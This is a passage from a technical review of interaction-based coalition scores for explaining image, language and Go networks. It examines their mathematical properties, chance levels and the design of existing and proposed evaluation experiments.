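| "rivaling blair", BERT-large | 0.391 and 0.466 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| "mesmerizing performances", BERT-large | 0.682 and 0.685 | 0.683 | 0.743 |
| "mesmerizing performances", LLaMA | 0.652 and 0.739 | 0.693 | 0.746 |

In the last two rows, Q is higher than both R′ scores, which is impossible under the paper's formulas. At least some of these figures therefore did not come from the formulas as printed, perhaps because of a misprint or an undescribed difference in the calculation. The discrepancy is small compared with the gap between the two word pairs in BERT-large, so it does not reverse their order.

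### How the scores change with the size of the group

If S contains only region i, every interaction that involves i contains all of S, so no interaction can involve only part of S. R(i), R′(i) and Q(S) therefore all equal 1, provided that the region's Shapley value is not zero, and ψ(S) equals φ(i). If S is the whole set of analysed regions, the only interaction that contains S is the one that involves all of them. Q(S) is then that interaction's share of the total size of all effects. For the four-region horse, this share is 0.

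A search for the grouping with the highest Q would therefore split the image into single regions. The scores can be used to compare two candidate groups, but not to show that grouping is better than not grouping. The comparison is also unfair if the groups differ in size, because R′(i) can only fall or stay the same as S grows. Adding a region to S leaves D(i) unchanged but removes from K every interaction that does not include the new region. When the neck joins the ear and muzzle, R′(ear) falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and R′(muzzle) from 1 to 0.67.

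Q usually falls as well, but it can rise, because the average now includes the new member's R′. The pair {ear, neck} has R′ scores of 0.4 and 1, so Q = 0.57. Adding the muzzle doesn't change either score, because the only interaction that contains the pair already includes the muzzle. The muzzle's score is 0.67, so Q rises to 0.6.

R(i) has no such regularity, because it is computed from net effects. Adding one region to the group can move it from its minimum of 0 to its maximum of 1. Suppose regions i, j and k have a joint effect of +3, i and j have a joint effect of −2, and i alone has an effect of +1. Region i's shares of these effects are +1, −1 and +1. For the pair {i, j}, the first two shares are containing and cancel, so R(i) = 0. For the trio {i, j, k}, only the first share is containing and the other two cancel, so R(i) = 1.

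If region j never affects the output, no interaction includes it, so no interaction can contain a group that includes it. This is the most awkward property for anyone who marks groups by hand. Adding a patch of ignored sky to the ear and muzzle lowers Q from 0.75 to 0, even though the network uses the ear and muzzle exactly as before. The R and R′ scores of the ear and muzzle also fall to 0, and the sky's are undefined because they require dividing zero by zero.

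Trained networks rarely ignore a region, but a region with little influence has nearly the same effect. K cannot exceed the D(i) of any member, so the least involved region limits the group's score. In the horse example, D(ear) = 5 and D(muzzle) = 3. If the added patch has an involvement of only 0.1, then Q cannot exceed 3 × 0.1 / (5 + 3 + 0.1), or about 0.04. A low score can therefore mean either that the network does not combine the regions or that the annotator included one cell too many. Rescoring the group with each member left out in turn would help to distinguish these cases, as long as the reader allows for the fact that smaller groups tend to score higher.

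Measures of a group's importance behave differently here. One requirement that Kępczyński and Skibski set for such measures is that adding an idle player must leave the group's value unchanged. The sum of Shapley values and the merged value both meet it, remaining at 6 and 5 when the patch of ignored sky is included.

### Acting as a unit and being important

Like the snow patches described earlier, two regions that each add 5 points independently have ψ = 0 and Q = 0 if the extraction lists them as separate effects. Yet together they add 10 points, enough to raise a probability from 1% to more than 99%. Like the fur patches, two regions whose only effect is a joint one of 0.01 have Q = 1.

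The second case would also be fragile in practice, because Q divides one tiny number by another when regions are unimportant. An effect of 0.01 is well below the errors that the extraction would allow for the two-region horse, so the effect could disappear and leave Q undefined, or a fluctuation of similar size could replace it.

Q is separate from importance even outside extreme cases. If every effect that involves a member of S becomes a hundred times larger or smaller, the numerators and denominators of all three scores change by the same factor, so the scores stay the same and cannot measure how much the group matters.

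ψ does depend on the size of the effects, but it is not a measure of importance either. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives the general form of a large family of interaction indices, which measure joint effects: each is a weighted sum over the sets that contain S. With AND interactions alone, ψ has this form, with weights |S|/|T|. Marichal and colleagues mention an older index built from the same coefficients, the chaining interaction index. Kępczyński and Skibski arrive at the same formula independently and classify it as a measure of synergy. One of their axioms for this class is that a group of two or more players scores zero if any of them always contributes the same amount, however large that amount is.

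Zheng and colleagues distinguish ψ from interaction metrics because those metrics usually keep the effect of each set separate, while ψ combines overlapping sets into one number. Harsanyi's measure, which supplies the AND effects, does keep them separate, but the Grabisch and Roubens index they cite alongside it also combines sets, by adding up effects over every set that contains S.

A perfect score is easiest to interpret when all the interactions are of the AND type. Marichal and colleagues define a partnership as a group whose members change nothing until all of them are present, so that the group behaves like a single player. Apart from groups with no effect at all, Q(S) = 1 exactly when S is a partnership. Lower values show how much of the members' involvement falls outside the partnership.

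An example from Kępczyński and Skibski shows how far this can diverge from importance. Players A and B produce one unit of output when both are present, C and D produce another, and there are no other effects. The table compares two of the possible pairs:

| Pair | Sum of Shapley values | Merged player | ψ | Q | Output lost if the pair leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
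| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The sum and the merged value do not distinguish the pairs. Q ranks A and B first, which is correct if the question is which pair works together. Kępczyński and Skibski argue that A and C may be the more important pair, because the other two players produce nothing without them.

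## Tests where the right grouping is known in advance

The most direct way to test R(i), R′(i) and Q(S) is to apply them to a network whose units the researcher already knows. Zheng and colleagues point out that a network does not necessarily learn the interactions that would be ideal for its task, so the task alone does not reveal its units. They therefore trained networks to reproduce simple formulas. A network that matches its formula on every input must also have the formula's interactions.

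### Networks trained on known formulas

Each formula is a weighted sum of products, and every input is either 0 or 1:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ · (product of the inputs in Tᵢ)

Zheng and colleagues made 20 formulas by choosing different sets Tᵢ, and trained multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers) to fit them.

Suppose f = 3abc + 2cd + de, all five inputs equal 1, and hiding an input sets it to 0. Each product then becomes 0 if any of its inputs is hidden, so it is an AND interaction whose effect equals its coefficient.

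Zheng and colleagues sorted coalitions into three classes. A purely faithful coalition lies inside at least one product, and no product includes only some of its members. A purely unfaithful coalition overlaps some products but lies inside none. A partially faithful coalition lies inside one product and partly overlaps another. In the example:

| Coalition | Class | R′ of each member | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
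| {a, b} | Purely faithful | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| {a, c} | Partially faithful | 1 and 0.5 | 0.67 |
| {a, d} | Purely unfaithful | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The trained networks gave these averages:

| Class | Mean R | Mean R′ | Mean Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely faithful | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Partially faithful | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Purely unfaithful | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

If the networks had fit the formulas perfectly and the extraction had been perfect, the top row would be 1 and the bottom row 0. The results are close to both, so the networks learned the formulas well and the extraction largely recovered their products. Either step could have failed. For the product abc alone, the extraction starts by assigning half the output to AND interactions and half to OR interactions, which gives a Q({a, b}) of only 0.44. Assigning the whole output to OR interactions would give 0.36, because describing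 one product takes seven OR effects. Scores near 0.95 therefore suggest that the search for a small list of effects usually found the right one.

In the top row, the mean Q is higher than the mean R′, although no coalition's Q can exceed the average of its members' R′ scores. The two columns may weight coalitions differently, for instance if each member of a large coalition counts separately towards the mean R′. If they don't, this is the same kind of discrepancy as in the published word-pair scores.

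The paper and the conference slides also define the classes slightly differently. In the slides, Zheng and colleagues require a purely faithful coalition to be contained in one product and share no inputs with any other product, and they define purely unfaithful coalitions as "others". If a formula contains the products abc and abd, {a, b} is purely faithful under the paper's definition but falls into "others" under the slides' definition, even though its scores are all 1 unless the two weights cancel. Few such coalitions can have been in the purely unfaithful class, since that class's mean Q is only 0.013.

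### What the formulas leave untested

The classes and the scores both depend on whether an interaction includes all of a coalition or only part of it. Once the extraction has recovered the products, purely faithful coalitions must therefore score 1 and purely unfaithful ones 0. This makes the experiment a good test of the extraction, but it provides no independent evidence that containment is the right definition of a unit. A perfect score also does not show that a coalition is the full unit. In the example, {a, b} gets the maximum Q even though the network never uses a and b without c.

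The weights do not affect the classes either. A coalition inside a product counts as purely faithful whether the product's weight is 0.01 or 10, so the experiment cannot show whether high-scoring coalitions matter to the output.

The formulas have no explicit OR terms, and adding them would make the right answer less clear. Products can express an OR as a + b − ab, as in the three-entry list for the two ears. Under the paper's rule, {a, b} is partially faithful here because a and b appear together in ab but also alone, and those three products give Q = 0.33. But the extraction should return a single OR interaction, which gives Q = 1. The class and the score would then disagree even if the network and the extraction were both perfect.

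Painting over part of a photograph to hide it may produce a picture unlike anything the network saw in training. The experiment also avoids this problem, because setting a binary input to 0 gives another valid input to the formula.

Zheng and colleagues report scores only for the trained networks, so the errors behind a mean of 0.948 could come from imperfect learning, imperfect extraction or both. Running the extraction on the formulas as well would show where the errors come from. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tests measures of interaction on tabular data this way, running each of its eight scenarios on both the true function and a fitted model, because a model can introduce interactions that the true function lacks.

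### A decoy patch beside a digit

Researchers can plant evidence in training images and check whether an explanation finds it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) does this with six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The test images have different backgrounds from the training images, so memorising backgrounds helps the classifier little. This is a reasonable way to establish where the evidence is, but not whether the network combines the parts of a shape.

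DecoyMNIST, a modified collection of handwritten digits, has the same limitation. Each training picture contains a small patch correlated with the correct digit, so a network can learn to use the patch instead of the handwriting. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset to test a method that groups interacting pixels with the help of an image segmenter. The aim was to find out whether the segmenter would push the explanation towards the digit even if the classifier relied on the patch.

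Mehrotra and colleagues present an example figure in which the patch is strongly highlighted. They conclude that the method captures the model's true reliance on the shortcut, but they report no success rate and no comparison with a network trained without decoys. The digit is still useful evidence for the label, so the patch's correlation with the label does not prove that the network used the patch. Hiding the patch and the digit in turn would help to show whether it did.

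Even if a network relied entirely on the patch, the patch's pixels might contribute independently, like the snow patches in the wolf example. The patch should then be prominent in the explanation but have a Q near 0. Mehrotra and colleagues did not compute R, R′ or Q.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a more controlled benchmark made of computer-drawn birds. Each bird has a neutral body with one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 6 pairs of wings and 9 tails attached, which gives 2,592 possible combinations. Fifty of these, chosen at random, are the classes. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and a human expert classified the test images with 97.4% accuracy.

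To remove a part, the software redraws the bird without it, so the background shows through. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, each labeled with every class that matches its remaining parts, with equal probability. This largely removes the worry that the network reacts to an unfamiliar mask instead of to the missing part.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. One of their tests removes each part in turn and compares the drop in the class score with the credit the explanation gave it. All the methods did poorly on this test, although many identified the important areas fairly well.

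The benchmark does not test scores given to groups of parts. Hesse and colleagues consider evaluation beyond individual concepts "not yet sensible", because most explanations give each feature its own number. That reason does not apply to coalition scores. With five parts, all 32 combinations of visible parts can be drawn, so computing exact scores for all 500 test images would take only 16,000 classifier runs.

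The class list determines what an ideal classifier should output. If k classes match the visible parts, each should receive a probability of 1/k. The log-odds are infinite when only one class matches, so the logarithm of the probability, −ln k, is easier to use. It rises from −3.9 with no parts visible to 0 for the full bird. For a typical class, the five parts, each shown alone, would add about 7.5 in total, nearly twice the 3.9 gained by showing them all together. Many combinations of parts are enough to identify the bird, and any further parts add nothing. *FunnyBirds* therefore contains a lot of planted redundancy, but no group of parts that the network must use as a unit.

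Redundancy also limits what removing a single part can show. With 50 classes chosen at random, a bird without its tail matches a second class in only about one case in seven on average, and removing any other part creates a second match less often. An ideal classifier would therefore usually give the same answer with any one part removed, even though it could not identify the bird with all five removed.

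In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) kept the same measure but reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable classes. They trained a ResNet50, a widely used image network, on 47,000 silhouettes and used another 470 to compare the explanations from six methods with the effects of removing single parts.

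No method came close to a perfect match. On a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, average scores ranged from 0.293 for LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the outputs for masked images, to 0.380 for two gradient-based methods. On a measure of how well the methods separate relevant from irrelevant areas, LIME scored highest, at 0.932, while the gradient-based methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56, about as well as a random map. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME's segmentation separates the bird from the background but does not lead to the right credit for each part. The ranking of methods therefore depends heavily on the measure, even when the effect of each part is known.

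### Shapes that matter only together

The closest existing template for a coalition test is a task in *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023). Every 64 × 64 image contains a T shape and an L shape, each made of four 8 × 8 pixel blocks. Each shape is either brighter or darker than its background. The image belongs to one class if both shapes are brighter or both are darker, and to the other if they differ. Neither shape alone gives any information about the class.

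Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each version of the task and compared sixteen explanation methods across their benchmark. Many popular methods did not significantly outperform random maps or simple edge detectors. But they measured only whether the highlighted pixels belong to the shapes, so an explanation that wrongly lists both shapes as independent evidence can still get a perfect score.

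The blocks would suit the coalition scores well: the eight shape blocks and two background blocks make ten regions, the number Zheng and colleagues used. The expected scores are less obvious. An ideal network needs only one visible block of each shape to tell whether that shape is bright or dark. If c is the rise in the log-odds of the correct class once it knows both, three OR interactions reproduce its output: +c for the four T blocks, +c for the four L blocks, and −c for all eight. These give:

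| Group | Expected Q |
|---|---|
| The four T blocks | 1 |
| All eight blocks | 0.33 |
| One T block and one L block | 0.33 |
| The four T blocks and a background block | 0 |

The T blocks score 1 because they can substitute for one another. The complete set of blocks scores much lower, although the network needs both shapes. Its ψ is −c, even though revealing all the blocks raises the output by c. If each whole shape were a single region, the pair would have one AND effect of c, with Q = 1 and ψ = c. The right score therefore depends on the chosen regions as well as the planted joint effect, so the researcher has to work out what the formulas should give for those regions.

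Clark and colleagues warn that a network may use only some of the planted pixels, and they accept any network with at least 80% accuracy. Checking a network's output on all 1,024 masked images would show whether it follows the expected rule.

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) offers a way to plant more complicated rules. Its synthetic images contain up to 16 visual patterns, and the rules for each class require several conditions to hold together, each of which any of several patterns can satisfy. The paper uses these images to test whether its own method selects the right rule, not to score groups of regions.

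### A test for the coalition scores

None of these image studies reports R, R′ or Q, and Zheng and colleagues' image experiments use groups that a person marked, not planted ones. A suitable test could use the bird-drawing software to create two new, equally sized classes, A and B. The beak and tail would match in 60% of class A and 40% of class B. Each beak and each tail would be equally common in both classes, so neither would be informative alone. One type of wing would appear in 95% of class A and 5% of class B, and one type of foot would appear independently at the same rates.

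For a bird with all the signs of class A, an ideal classifier's log-odds would rise by 0.4 once both the beak and the tail were visible, and by 2.9 each for the wings and the feet. The beak and tail should then have Q = 1 despite their small effect, while the wings and feet should have Q = 0 even though they add 5.9 points together. A measure of importance would rank the pairs the other way round, so the test would show which property the scores detect.

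It would also expose the ambiguity in the AND–OR split. The wings and feet could instead be described by one AND effect and one OR effect on the pair, which would give them Q = 1 as well. Only running the extraction would show which list it finds.

The researcher should first check that the network's outputs for the 32 combinations match the ideal ones, then score all ten pairs of parts. Repeating the analysis on the same network with grid cells and a fixed stand-in colour would then show how much of the result holds under the conditions Zheng and colleagues used to score real photographs.

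## Annotated against random regions in trained networks

Nobody knows in advance which regions of a real photograph a network combines. So when Zheng and colleagues tested their scores on trained image classifiers, they had a person choose groups of regions that should score well and compared these with randomly drawn groups.

### The image experiment

Zheng and colleagues used two networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. VGG-11 has eleven layers in sequence, while ResNet-20 has twenty layers and connections that skip some of them. The researchers picked ten regions by hand in each picture. They used a set of these regions that showed a clear visual concept as the annotated coalition and compared it with a random set. The random sets must come from the same ten regions, because the interactions cover only those.

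The text describes one annotated coalition, a horse's head made up of regions x0, x1 and x4 in a CIFAR-10 picture. (The regions are supposedly numbered x1 to x10, so the code probably counts from zero.) Zheng and colleagues report that annotated groups like this one had high Q, R and R′ scores, while random groups had low ones. They present results for both networks on both datasets, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to one network.

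The size of the gap is harder to judge. The scores appear only in four figures of example pictures, and the text doesn't report the average for either kind of group, the number of pictures, how much the scores vary between pictures, or any statistical test. It also doesn't explain how the researchers chose the pictures, or whether the person who marked the groups had already seen the scores. This matters because an annotated group that is no better than any other will still beat a random group about half the time, so it would be easy to fill a figure with favourable examples.

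Other papers in this field report more detail. Mehrotra and colleagues give means and standard deviations over five runs when they compare explanation methods. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples* (2025) extracts AND and OR interactions from the same two types of network on the same two datasets, and typically averages over 50 pictures. It also specifies that it hides a region by setting the region's values to zero in the output of an early layer. The paper draws its ten regions at random from a 5 × 5 grid, so human judgments about what makes up a horse or a digit don't affect the selection.

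Even the size of the regions is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues divided each picture into "8 × 8 regions", which most naturally means a grid with eight cells on each side. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) divides CIFAR-10 pictures this way, into 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. But the phrase could also mean regions that are 8 pixels wide and 8 pixels high:

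| For a 32 × 32 picture | Grid of 8 × 8 cells | Regions of 8 × 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Regions in the picture | 64 | 16 |
| Share of the picture covered by ten regions | 16% | 63% |
| Pixels in a head made of three regions | 48 | 192 |

The MNIST pictures do not help decide between the two readings. They are 28 pixels wide, which is not a multiple of 8, so either reading requires that the researchers padded or resized the pictures or used unequal regions. If the grid reading is right, the analysis leaves out five sixths of each picture.

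### What chance alone would give

Whether a score of 0.5 is high depends on what an arbitrary group of regions would score. Suppose each set of regions has effects of total size 1, so that the network favours no group. Ten regions form 1,023 non-empty sets. Each set's effects are split equally among its members, so each region receives 1,023/10 = 102.3 in total.

For a triple, 128 of these sets contain all three members. One has three regions, seven have four, 21 have five, and so on up to the single set of ten. The share that each member receives from these sets is

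1/3 + 7/4 + 21/5 + 35/6 + 35/7 + 21/8 + 7/9 + 1/10 = 20.6

R′ is therefore 20.6/102.3 = 0.202 for every member. Q is the harmonic mean of the R′ scores, so it is also 0.202. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Regions in the group | Possible groups among ten regions | R′ and Q if all effects are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 0.445 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.202 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.043 |

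A random group of four would therefore score less than half as much as an annotated group of three, even in a network that responds no differently to annotated and random groups. Zheng and colleagues do not report matching the sizes of their annotated and random groups. If they did not, part of the gap could come from size.

The chance level also depends on how many regions the interactions join. Suppose every interaction joins k of the ten regions, and all sets of that size have equal effects. Given that an interaction includes region i, the probability that it also includes one particular other region is (k − 1)/9, which is the score of every pair. For triples, the corresponding fraction is (k − 1)(k − 2)/72.

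| Regions in each interaction | Score of any pair | Score of any triple |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

In a network whose interactions mostly join eight regions, an arbitrary triple would score 0.58 and could easily be mistaken for a faithful coalition. This matters in practice because, as *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples* points out, noise in the network's output most affects interactions among many regions. An interaction among k regions is computed by adding and subtracting 2ᵏ outputs, so independent errors in those outputs produce an error that grows as the square root of 2ᵏ. If the outputs were only this kind of noise, a pair would score about 0.54 and a triple about 0.29 before the search for a short list of effects.

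R(i) has no fixed chance level, because it depends on how positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose, for example, that the net effect of every set is drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The median R(i) for a member of a triple is then 0.30, but a quarter of the scores are below 0.15 and another quarter are above 0.50. A few high R scores in selected pictures are therefore weak evidence, even when the random group beside them scores low.

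### Why random groups score low

Trained networks may have a few strong interactions instead of a thousand equal ones, which makes the comparison very different. Suppose the only interaction among the ten regions joins four of them. Of the 120 possible triples, only 4 lie inside those four regions and get the maximum score, so a random triple has about a 3% chance of getting it. Another 96 include one or two of the four regions and score 0. The remaining 20 include none of the four, so their scores are undefined.

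A low score for a random group is thus what the definition leads us to expect in such a network, and the low score says little about whether the scores recognise meaning. The high score for the annotated group is more informative, but there is a simpler way to get it than by finding a visual concept. Since one ignored region reduces a whole group's Q to zero, a random group scores low as soon as it includes a region that the network does not use. This happens often, even when most of the ten regions matter:

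| Ignored regions among the ten | Triples that include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 92% |

An annotated group can score above average simply because the annotator avoided regions that the network ignores, as a person marking a horse's head avoids patches of empty sky. Suppose the network ignores three of the ten regions and gives equal effects to every set of the other seven. Any triple from the seven then has a Q of 0.18, while any triple that includes both used and ignored regions has a Q of 0. An annotated triple from the seven scores more than three times the average for all triples with a defined score, which is 0.05, even though every other triple from the seven scores just as high.

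The problem could be severe on MNIST, where most of each picture is black. If the stand-in value is also black, hiding a background cell leaves the picture unchanged. The network cannot respond to such a cell, so every random group that includes one scores zero. Zheng and colleagues do not give the stand-in value for the image experiment, so it is unclear whether this happened.

Even some cells that contain part of a digit may be dispensable. In *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, one network reveals an image piece by piece and another classifies it from the revealed pieces. This system reached nearly 90% accuracy on MNIST with ten pixels. VGG-11 and ResNet-20 were trained for a different purpose, but the result shows how much redundant evidence a digit contains. If the other cells stayed visible during the extraction, hiding any of the ten chosen cells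 may have barely changed the output, and the scores would then depend mostly on small fluctuations.

One remedy is to compare the annotated group with random groups whose regions are about equally involved in interactions, as measured by the denominator of R′(i), which the researcher already has for each region. This would remove much of the advantage that comes from avoiding unused regions.

It would not remove the advantage that annotated regions have from adjoining one another, since random regions are usually scattered. Both networks begin with small filters that combine nearby pixels, so two adjoining cells can interact because an edge crosses their border, whether or not they belong to the same object. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) similarly notes that tests that hide random sets of single pixels treat pixels as independent, although pixels in a photograph are strongly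 correlated and form edges, textures and object parts. The paper hides connected areas instead, and cautions that any choice of what to hide biases the evaluation.

An untrained copy of the network, with the same filters in the same arrangement but random settings, would help separate the effect of the filters from the effect of learning. Scoring the same groups in the copy takes another 1,024 runs per picture. If the horse's head still scored well above the scattered groups, the gap would come at least partly from the network's construction and the picture.

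### Scoring every triple

The researcher can make a stronger comparison without any further runs. Once they have extracted the interactions for a picture, they can score all 120 triples among the ten regions, instead of one or two random ones, and report the rank of the annotated triple. Scoring each triple means adding up the interactions of the 128 sets that contain it, which takes about 15,000 additions for the whole picture.

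*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses this design for a different problem, finding groups of training examples that a model needs in combination. The paper ranks all 220 possible triples of 12 example groups by the size of their estimated joint effect. It then uses average precision to measure how highly the ranking places the triples known to supply every required piece of information. Average precision is higher when the correct triples are nearer the top. If there is only one correct triple, as with one annotated head, it equals 1 divided by that triple's rank.

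The four-region horse from the earlier worked example shows what such a ranking can add. It has six possible pairs:

| Pair | Q |
|---|---|
| Muzzle and neck | 0.80 |
| Ear and muzzle | 0.75 |
| Ear and neck | 0.57 |
| Ear and grass | 0.33 |
| Muzzle and grass | 0 |
| Neck and grass | 0 |

If an annotator marked the ear and muzzle as the head, the pair would score 0.75, while a random pair such as the muzzle and grass would score 0. The annotated pair is a good grouping but not the best one, because the muzzle and neck score higher in the full list, although nobody would call them a body part.

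Ranks also allow a simple statistical test. If an annotated triple is no different from the others, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 120. It will then be among the top six in 5% of pictures, and its average rank over many pictures should be about 60. With 20 pictures, an average of 48 or better would occur by chance only about 5% of the time, so even a small study could detect a consistent preference. The test requires no assumptions about the size or number of the interactions, so it is more useful than a comparison with 0.202.

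The researcher should then repeat the ranking among adjacent triples only, to see whether the annotated head beats other connected patches, such as part of the head with part of the background. The existing selection of regions is poorly suited to this test. If four of the ten regions form a square and the others are scattered, there are only four adjacent triples, and the annotated one will come first in a quarter of pictures by chance. It would therefore take many pictures to show a preference. With 20 pictures, the annotated triple would come first five times on average by chance, and nine or more times in about 4% of such samples.

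A solid block of ten cells would work better. A block two cells high and five wide contains 22 adjacent triples, and the researcher could place it across the boundary between the horse and the background, so that some triples cover the animal, some the background and some both. If the annotated triple still ranked near the top, neither its compactness nor its distance from empty sky could easily explain the result.

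### Words in a sentence and stones on a board

Zheng and colleagues used a similar design for language. They chose ten words from each film review by hand, marked natural phrases, and compared these phrases with other word groups. The published examples include numbers that can be compared with 0.445, the chance level for a pair among ten words.

The phrase "mesmerizing performances" is well above that level in both BERT-large and LLaMA, whether its Q is the published value of nearly 0.75 or the value just under 0.7 that its R′ scores imply. "Rivaling blair", which cuts the film title *The Blair Witch Project* in half, had a Q of 0.425 in BERT-large. Zheng and colleagues call this pair unfaithful. But any pair would score almost exactly 0.425 if the network had no preference, so the pair is unremarkable and its score is not evidence that the network keeps the two words apart.

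The R scores differ more, at 0.690 and 0.677 for the words of the first pair and 0.145 and 0.250 for those of the second. But R is also the noisiest of the three scores. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, about one in five R scores for a pair would be 0.690 or higher, and about one in seven would be 0.145 or lower.

As a control, "rivaling blair" has an advantage over the scattered regions in the image experiment because its words are adjacent and it is the same size as the annotated pair, but it comes from a different review. If interactions typically join eight words in one sentence and five or six in the other, every pair in the first sentence will tend to score higher. A fairer comparison would be with "blair witch" in the same sentence, or with all 45 pairs of the ten chosen words.

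A low score for a coalition that mixes relevant and irrelevant words does not imply a "representation flaw", although Zheng and colleagues suggest that such coalitions usually indicate one. A network that does not treat "rivaling blair" as a unit is handling the sentence sensibly, and a high score for such a pair would be more worrying.

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied the value network of the Go program KataGo, which estimates the probability that White will win from a given position. They treated ten stones, five of each colour, as the input variables, and hid a stone by removing it from the board. Many interactions involved a large number of stones and were hard to read, so they looked for coalitions, smaller combinations of stones that several interactions share. For example, a coalition of three stones might appear within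 one interaction of four stones and another of five.

Removing stones caused a problem similar to that of masking photographs. Real games have about as many white stones as black, so the value network was rarely trained on lopsided boards, and its estimates for them were biased. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the output to reduce this bias. Zheng and colleagues did the same when they returned to KataGo, adjusting the log-odds according to how many more white stones than black remained among the ten.

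In both studies, the researchers calculated the coalition attribution ψ of each candidate shape, but not R, R′ or Q. ψ is positive when the shape's joint effects favour White on balance and negative when they favour Black. Neither study therefore shows whether the stones act only as a unit.

Zheng and colleagues used classical shapes marked by professional players as candidates, and added the sets with the strongest interactions. A set's own interaction counts in full towards its ψ, so a large ψ for one of the added sets is partly a result of how the researchers selected it.

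Zhou and colleagues found many shapes that matched professional players' understanding and a few that conflicted with it. In the later study, five expert players examined more positions. They excluded coalitions of more than six stones, which they considered mostly negligible and probably noise. Some of the remaining coalitions did not fit the experts' intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people judge shapes by reading a few moves ahead, while the value network has learned statistical patterns from a vast number of games. The experts said they learned something new from the unfamiliar shapes.

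The unfamiliar shapes are interesting if they are real, but the experts' reaction cannot show that they are. A shape may look strange because KataGo has learned something that people have missed, or because the extraction went wrong. One way to find out would be to play out positions with and without the shape.

### What agreement with people can show

The Go study also shows a problem with the image experiment. Zheng and colleagues accept that KataGo need not group stones as people do, and they present shapes unfamiliar to players as possible discoveries, but for photographs they treat agreement with people as a success. If agreement supports the method and disagreement reveals new knowledge, neither outcome can count against the scores.

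The image experiment can show that VGG-11 and ResNet-20 combine the parts of a horse's head if we already trust the scores, or it can support the scores if we already know that the networks combine those parts, but it cannot establish both at once. Zheng and colleagues describe the experiment in the first way, as a check on whether the networks represent "natural coalitions in human cognition". But in their summary for general readers, they also use the results to recommend the method, stating that it "aligned better with human intuition", although the experiments include no rival method for comparison.

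Agreement with an annotator is evidence of plausibility, and it supports faithfulness only if the network groups regions the way people do. If a network combines a hoof with a stretch of fence rather than the parts of the head with each other, the head should get a low Q. An annotator who expected a high Q would count this as a failure, even though the low score was correct. A faulty score that favoured compact patches in the middle of the picture would still agree with the annotator.

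Heatmap evaluations face the same problem. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) measures how well each method's highlighted pixels fall inside a hand-drawn box around the object, and separately how well the method predicts changes in the output when the input changes. It treats these as different perspectives on a method. The first test uses only images in which the box covers less than a third of the area, which also limits how well a random heatmap can score. The image experiment for the coalition scores has no comparable safeguard.

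*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes the field's shift from heatmaps that look plausible, to tests of how the prediction changes when regions are removed or restored, to methods that work with whole groups of regions. The coalition scores belong to the third stage, but the image evidence for them still relies on visual plausibility, the standard of the first.

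An evaluation can use photographs without relying on human judgement. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) combines several pictures into a grid and controls which parts of it can influence a class score, so some regions are known to have no influence, whatever a person sees in them. Any coalition that includes a disconnected region should have a Q of zero. This would be a useful check on the extraction, but an easy one to pass, because it shows only which regions can matter and not which of them the network combines.

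The annotated comparison still has some value. Networks that classify photographs well probably use parts of objects at least some of the time, so faithful scores should be higher for such parts on average. If annotated groups had scored no better than random ones in all four combinations of network and dataset, there would have been reason to doubt the scores, the extraction or the annotations. The positive result removes that doubt, but size, adjacency and the avoidance of unused regions could each have produced it even if the meaning of the parts had no effect.

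A more demanding test would compare two networks on the same picture. The researcher could train one on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs in which every horse stands in front of the same distinctive fence, then score the horse's head in both. Any difference in score must come from the networks, since the annotation is the same. But Q might not be lower in the second network, even if that network relies almost entirely on the fence, because Q does not depend on the strength of the effects. It would fall only if the network stopped combining the parts of the head. The researcher would also have to hide the head and the fence in turn to measure how much each one matters.

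## Do image networks contain the few strong interactions the scores assume?

With ten regions, the extraction returns up to 2,048 effects, and the numerator of Q for a group of three uses 256 of them. A reader can trace a score to particular combinations of regions if the effects are sparse, meaning that a few are large and the rest are close to zero. If hundreds are similar in size, the score is an average over too many combinations for anyone to inspect.

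Papers in this field claim that the list reproduces the classifier's output on every masked image and that it is sparse. Exact reproduction follows from algebra and holds for any function, as shown earlier. Sparsity is an empirical claim about trained networks, and it could be false. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a function that isn't sparse. If the output depends only on whether the number of visible regions is odd or even, every set has an AND effect.

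### How many interactions stand out

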